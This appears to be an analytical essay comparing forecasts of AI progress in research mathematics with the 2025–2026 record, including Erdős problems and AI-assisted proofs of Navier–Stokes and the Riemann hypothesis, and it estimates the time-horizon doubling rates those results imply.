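In 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt thought AI would probably do high-quality research on its own by 2040, but probably not by 2030. That March he bet Besiroglu that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost similar to a human expert's. Litt gave odds of three to one, so he could expect to profit only if he put AI's chance of success below 25%.

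*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives more detailed terms. The paper must be in number theory and match the standard of the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. The AI may use $100,000 of computing power per paper, without detailed mathematical guidance. Litt himself decides whether it has succeeded. Manifold traders put the chance of success at 63%.

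In February 2026, with four years left on his bet, Litt wrote that he now expected to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his statement, in which he says he had slowly changed his mind over the past year. He now thinks he had forecast too late a date, but this will remain his opinion until somebody produces the paper.

AI researchers had made more cautious forecasts about AI in general. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, surveyed them in 2023, and their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that this was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and that changes in wording alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. AI could master mathematics decades before it masters every other task,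 so its proving theorems doesn't show that the 2047 date is wrong.

### Millennium Prize Problems

The clearest forecasts about research mathematics concern the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Mathematicians had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000, which gave forecasters little to extrapolate from. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

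The table's market figures come from *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* (Manifold), *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) and *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024). The dates given are when the prices were saved, not when the questions opened.

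| Date | Forecasters | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| before July 2025 | 73 people on Metaculus | AI solves one before July 2025 | 1% |
| July 2025 | Manifold traders | AI solves one before 2030 | 31% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus users | the next one solved falls to AI | 38% |
| June 2026 | 17 people on Metaculus | AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it | median December 2035 |

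The first forecast was right, and the others look too low or too late. Read strictly, the last is still unresolved because it requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but its forecasters gave only a 26.5% chance to any date before 2030. Their median was June 2035 in November 2025 and has since shifted later by six months, while AI was solving more and more open problems. There were only 17 forecasters, so one or two people could have caused the shift.

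A larger group of experts was nearly as cautious. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked 339 people from industry, academia and policy how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives this wording. Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports a figure of 20% for 2030, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% for 2040.

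If the chance were the same every year, 20% over the five years from late 2025 would mean

$$1 - 0.8^{1/5} \approx 4.4\%$$

for the first year, which is when it happened. The panel's target was also easier than the one on Metaculus, because help from AI was enough.

People who were building AI for mathematics came closer. In a 2024 interview, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, the founders of the AI company Harmonic, guessed that AI would win the olympiad in 2024 or 2025. It did so in 2025. They guessed that the first Millennium problem would be solved in 2028 by people and AI working together, or otherwise in 2029, and the Riemann hypothesis "maybe" in 2029. The transcript in *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028* also has "Not via Stokes might be 2026", which is almost certainly a mishearing of Navier–Stokes. If so, they got the year right for that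 problem and were three years late for Riemann. They were giving quick answers to an interviewer and gave no probabilities, and founders have a commercial reason to name early dates.

### Judgement compared with trends

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers the most systematic comparison of judgement with extrapolation. By 2025, 38 of its questions had known answers. On those questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule.

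That result covers renewable energy and weapons as well as AI. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Mathematics benchmarks fit neither description, and the forecasting record on them is mixed.

In 2021, the only published trend for MATH related scores to model size, and it implied that a 40% score needed an impossibly large model. Hypermind's forecasters expected real progress but were still far too cautious. Oofou's calculation from METR's trend predicted olympiad gold better than the superforecasters and most of the markets did. Cotra raised the software trend's projection from just under 20 hours to 24, but by her own later estimate the increase should have been several times larger.

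The strongest evidence for extrapolation comes from Tier 4 in 2026. The log-odds trend calculated earlier from two scores, both public by March, reaches 90% in early December. Traders in May gave a 4% chance to any score that high. But the trend was also too slow. Nobody is known to have published that forecast in March, which matters because a successful trend line is easy to find once the result is known.

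Extrapolating a trend can also give dates that are too early, especially if the forecaster assumes the trend will speed up. The *AI 2027* scenario assumed accelerating progress. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same authors, estimated that AI was progressing about 70–90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. At 80% of the predicted speed, a development expected after twelve months would take fifteen. The estimate covers AI in general, and progress in mathematics may have been faster.

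In AI Digest's 2025 survey, people who expected AI to outperform human workers at everything by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Which forecasts people remember

Most of the famous forecasts in this record were too late, but that is weak evidence that forecasters usually are. People quote the 2.3% chance given to olympiad gold because AI went on to achieve it. The 1% chance given to solving a Millennium problem before July 2025 was a good forecast but is rarely quoted, and neither are the traders who expected FrontierMath scores above 50% that year.

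Long deadlines make this problem worse, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can close early only if it happens. Suppose forecasters correctly gave each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of happening by 2030, spread evenly over five years. About four would happen in the first year. Anyone who looked only at the settled questions would then find four underestimates and no overestimates, even though every forecast was sound. In late 2026, the Millennium forecasts for 2030 and 2040 have the same problem.

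The misses also overlap, because MATH, olympiad gold and FrontierMath all measure progress in the same few families of models. Someone who underestimated reasoning models in 2022 would have missed on several questions for that one reason. A single event also doesn't refute a low probability such as Christiano's 8%, since events given that probability should happen about one time in twelve. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can tell whether a forecaster was badly calibrated or just unlucky.

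It is fairer to fix the questions in advance and count all of them, as AI Digest did for 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of its five benchmarks, FrontierMath and a set of machine-learning research problems. It was too high for software engineering (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low for computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). The largest miss was in cybersecurity, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

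## When AI solved open problems, compared with the extrapolated dates

The earliest date in the sensitivity table is December 2026, for a problem that takes a person 167 hours. By then AI systems had solved hundreds of open problems, including two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The extrapolated dates look much too late, but how late depends on how the systems got these results and what the formula was meant to predict.

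### From web searches to new proofs

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to a batch of Erdős problems. Mathematicians had already published these solutions, and GPT-5 had found them on the web. Gary Marcus, in *Erdosgate*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the announcement "embarrassing". Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers, said afterwards that he had been excited about how well models search and connect existing research, not about models discovering results on their own.

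A forecaster who counted this as solving a 2,000-hour problem would have concluded that AI had gone through 10.4 doublings in six months, or one every 18 days.

The genuine advances of 2025 were smaller. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues worked on 67 problems with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and repeatedly improves them. By late May 2025 it had slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fallen short on eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any one of these results with a few months' work.

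In the winter, Aletheia solved four out of 700 Erdős problems. In May 2026, George Tsoukalas and colleagues described an agent that uses language models to propose proof strategies and checks each step in Lean. The agent solved nine more, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). Epoch AI counted 652 problems still unsolved among the 1,217 in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's catalogue.

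On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a new model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, it was a general-purpose model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

### July and August 2026

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude Fable, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume, is a non-zero constant. The problem suits AI well because a single map can refute the conjecture, and a computer can check that map quickly.

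OpenAI's ten results followed on 1 August. They include the first groups known not to be "sofic", which answers a central question in group theory, and new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls the ten a selection and reports that the tokens for all the successful solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model formalised the arguments in Lean. Willison (2026) mistook the $2,000 for the cost of solving each problem, which is ten times too high, but he also noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

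In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the company had tried other major problems and failed, and that there were "no Millennium Prize problems (yet)". Brown added that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could spend far more.

Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Fable, which the public could already use. With a generic prompt and no internet access, Fable solved five within a day. One of them is to determine how quickly the chance of winning a certain kind of quantum game falls when players must win many copies at once. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years on this question as a graduate student and proved a weaker version in 2016. A month before OpenAI's announcement, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the full version, and it had made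 little progress.

On 10 August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis when a member of staff asked it to. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude instead proved that the minimum share of these zeros on the line is larger than mathematicians had previously shown. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". A proof of the hypothesis came a little over three months later.

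### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem on 5 September, five weeks after Brown's remark. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that this can happen when a fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company's AI agents found a proof. The company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, using a model it had been training since 28 August. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave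 them the Euler solution, and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise the proof in Lean.

People had also done much of the mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers, each harmless by itself. By 2023 they could make a version of the Euler equations break down, but only with a force that wasn't smooth. The remaining step was to make the force smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on the pair's work, as did a rival effort by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster.

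### The October release

By 21 September the new model had solved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to Hindustan Times (2026), but didn't publish which ones the model had failed to solve. Lean code accompanied 127 of the solutions.

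These results took much less computing than Navier–Stokes. The average one took about as much as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat that claim as unverified until other people can run the model. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, not the proofs themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI did soon withdraw three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code.

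The release included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeta function has no zeros in a strip near the edge of the region where they can occur. Mowshowitz lists it among the few results that took more than one prompt.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct after running several independent proof checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

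Alpöge and an internal version of Claude did this together. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting but depends on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. To replace that technique, Alpöge chose to use a long chain of transformations, and Claude supplied crucial steps, including how long the chain should be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he doesn't yet consider himself an expert in the parts Claude worked out. His timeline, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), starts with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the work took about six weeks.

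### The doubling time these dates imply

All these results came before the earliest date in the sensitivity table. For a 2,000-hour problem, the table gives November 2027 at the fastest rate, a three-month doubling time, and May 2031 at the slowest. The Riemann proof came a year before the earlier of these dates. If it counts as a 20,000-hour problem, it came 22 months before the date for the fastest rate and more than six years before the date for the slowest.

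Rearranging the formula as $d = T/n$ gives the doubling time that would have made each extrapolated date correct. The table below again starts from a horizon of 1.5 hours on 16 April 2025.

| Result | Date | If 167 hours | If 2,000 hours | If 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 20 May 2026 | 59 days | 38 days | 29 days |
| OpenAI's ten results | 1 August 2026 | 69 days | 45 days | 34 days |
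| Navier–Stokes | 5 September 2026 | 75 days | 49 days | 37 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | 86 days | 56 days | 43 days |

AI resolved the unit distance conjecture 13 months after April 2025. If it was a 2,000-hour problem, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled 10.4 times in those 13 months, or once every 38 days. That is more than three times as fast as the estimate for software tasks, which is one doubling every four months.

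A 38-day doubling time is hard to believe as a real rate, because it would have taken the software horizon from 1.5 hours to a full working year by May 2026. A four-month doubling time would have taken it to about 14 hours, close to the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks. Models reached that limit the same month, so the software trend was roughly on schedule where METR could still measure it.

The same calculation gives even stranger answers for easier results. If "a few months" of expert work means 500 hours, AlphaEvolve's improvements of May 2025 were 8.4 doublings beyond o3's horizon. They came six weeks after o3's release, which would imply a doubling every five days. AlphaEvolve hadn't improved at that rate. It searches through large numbers of candidate constructions, which a computer can do much faster than a person, so the months an expert would need are a poor measure of how hard the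 task was for AlphaEvolve.

Human hours are also a misleading measure of task length when people have already done most of the work. Mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes question since the 1930s, but the agents started from the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Nobody knows how long a specialist who knew that earlier method would have needed to make the force smooth, which is the relevant task length.

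Mathematicians may have made few serious attempts at some of the other problems. One mathematician quoted by Mowshowitz finds AI terrifying when it solves a problem in somebody else's field, but when the problem is in his own field, he knows that only one colleague had seriously tried it in the past decade.

### The hit rate

Much of the gap disappears once the hit rate is taken into account. The formula dates a 50% success rate, whereas the 2026 record consists of successes picked out from a much larger number of attempts. METR's curve can convert one into the other. If a model solves a share $q$ of the problems of length $t$, its 50% horizon $h$ satisfies

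$$\log_2\frac{t}{h} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

In October OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, so $q$ is about 9.3%. With METR's average steepness of 0.6, the model's 50% horizon is 3.8 doublings below the length of the problems. If these were 2,000-hour problems, that horizon was about 144 hours. Going from 1.5 hours to 144 takes 6.6 doublings, which over the 538 days from April 2025 to the October release is a doubling time of 82 days.

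That is a doubling time of 2.7 months, close to the three months Oofou had assumed for mathematics. A forecaster using his figure would have predicted that models would solve one in eleven 2,000-hour problems in December 2026, two months after they did.

The 9.3% is uncertain. Some families contain several results, and if each of the 719 remaining manuscripts settled a different one of the 4,000 problems, the hit rate would be 18% and the doubling time 69 days. If only the solutions with Lean code count, the hit rate would be about 3% and the doubling time 115 days. Some of the manuscripts report progress on a problem, not a full solution, which lowers the true hit rate. OpenAI also chose the problems and may have left out those that looked hopeless.

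GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Erdős can be used to test the two trends. Astra, which came out in September, solved only 3% of the set's 68 open problems. If horizons had doubled every 38 days, Astra's would have been about 13,600 hours at release, and a 3% score would imply that a typical problem takes a person nearly 400 years of full-time work. On the four-month trend, Astra's horizon would have been about 27 hours, and the same score would imply that a typical problem takes about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work, which is far more believable.

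Aletheia's much lower success rate also fits surprisingly well. Solving four of 700 problems implies a horizon 8.6 doublings shorter than the time the problems take. If they took 2,000 hours, the horizon was about five hours, which is what METR measured for the best model on software tasks that winter. The agreement must be partly luck, since most of the problems Aletheia solved were elementary and probably needed far less than 2,000 hours. All these conversions also depend on the far end of a curve that METR fitted to tasks of 30 hours or less, and nobody has tested whether the curve keeps its shape at hundreds or thousands of hours.

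### Many agents and large budgets

The formula has no term for how many copies of a model work on a problem. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. This is an upper limit because many of the agents joined partway through. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours.

Time horizons are measured in human hours, so neither of these figures can be used as the length of the problem. The doubling times they would give, 26 days from the 880,000 hours and 86 days from the 88 hours on the clock, are meaningless.

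Extra agents can still bring a solution forward by years. Suppose that one attempt has a chance $p$ of success and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 10,000 agents will almost certainly succeed. On METR's curve, a task with that chance of success is 11.5 doublings longer than the model's 50% horizon, which is nearly four years of progress at a four-month doubling time. Running many agents is useful when they write proofs in Lean, because a program can then find the correct proof among the failed attempts.

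But GPT-5's shrinking gains from repeated runs on FrontierMath suggest that real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI's agents could do better than repeated runs by exchanging ideas, but they could also share a mistake. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 10,000 agents were necessary or 500 would have been enough.

The thinking budget per problem varied widely. The successful solutions in August cost about $200 each. Willison priced the 300 billion output tokens from the whole September effort at $15 million, using Astra's public rates. Navier–Stokes used 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at the same rates, in line with Bubeck's estimate of several million dollars. The $6.5 million is more than 30,000 times the August cost per solution, although the two figures use different models' prices.

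Including failed attempts would raise the August figure but make little difference overall. If Astra's success rate was also 9%, ten successes would have taken about 108 attempts, which at $200 each would have cost around $22,000 in total.

So when Brown said that OpenAI had solved no Millennium problem, he was describing what the model could do on a small budget. A forecaster who took his remark as the state of the art would have been wrong within five weeks. By then, though, OpenAI had changed both the model and the budget, and it hasn't published a test that separates their effects, such as giving Astra 130 billion tokens for the same problem.

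### Unreleased models and new training

None of the models behind the biggest results was public when it produced them. OpenAI describes the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which had been released only two days before the proof was finished. OpenAI had still not released the newer model when it published the October results. Anyone extrapolating from public models was therefore at least one generation behind, in addition to the ordinary release lag.

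Extrapolating a trend also means assuming that new training methods will keep arriving at the usual rate. OpenAI saw a "step change" in a model it had begun training on 28 August, and within 24 days that model had solved more than 100 open problems. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement what was new about the training, so forecasters can't tell whether to expect another step change.

Fable's solutions to five of the August problems are evidence that some of the apparent jump came from people finally asking models to solve them. Those five were within reach of a public model, and nobody had published solutions because nobody had tried hard enough with it. The mathematician Elliot Glazer, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the August results owed a lot to a concerted effort by OpenAI and that Astra was not a step change over the company's earlier model Sol. However, Alpöge knew that another model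 had solved all ten problems, an advantage that someone choosing among thousands of open problems doesn't have.

The date of a solution therefore depends partly on when a company decided to work on the problem. OpenAI began its Millennium effort because of a false rumour. Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes.

### What the solutions leave open

A model that solves hundreds of open problems may still fail on any particular one. OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it was given in October. In September the company had tried all the open Millennium problems and solved only Navier–Stokes. After the Riemann proof, the price of a bet that somebody would resolve another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought the old price had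 been too low.

People also still chose the questions. OpenAI's staff picked the 4,000 problems, and Alpöge picked the approach to Riemann. The economist Joshua Gans, whom Mowshowitz quotes on the October release, thinks nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, see a danger in treating open problems as a benchmark. In an open letter that more than 8,000 colleagues have signed, they warn that companies may close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

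Other mathematicians were astonished. Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would have won a Fields Medal at once. Steven Strogatz compared the new bound on matrix multiplication to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by more than half a metre. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, was thrilled to see it solved but called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

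The hardest of these questions to settle is whether AI has built new theory. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics, or a new link between separate areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes this and adds that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it meets that expectation. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found that the quasi-Riemann proof mostly used familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. The Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

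Mathematicians have had trouble understanding some of these proofs. The Fields medallist James Maynard was "super excited" about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports his view that no human fully understands it yet. Yuen had similar trouble with a far shorter proof, the August one about quantum games, which starts from his own paper. He expected to be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he couldn't see why anyone would have thought of the approach.

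Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team has already compressed the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' letter and also advises OpenAI, says a problem's importance eventually shows in the new avenues it opens. The unit distance result has had the most time to do so, and by August OpenAI could list five later papers that build on it. One of them disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.
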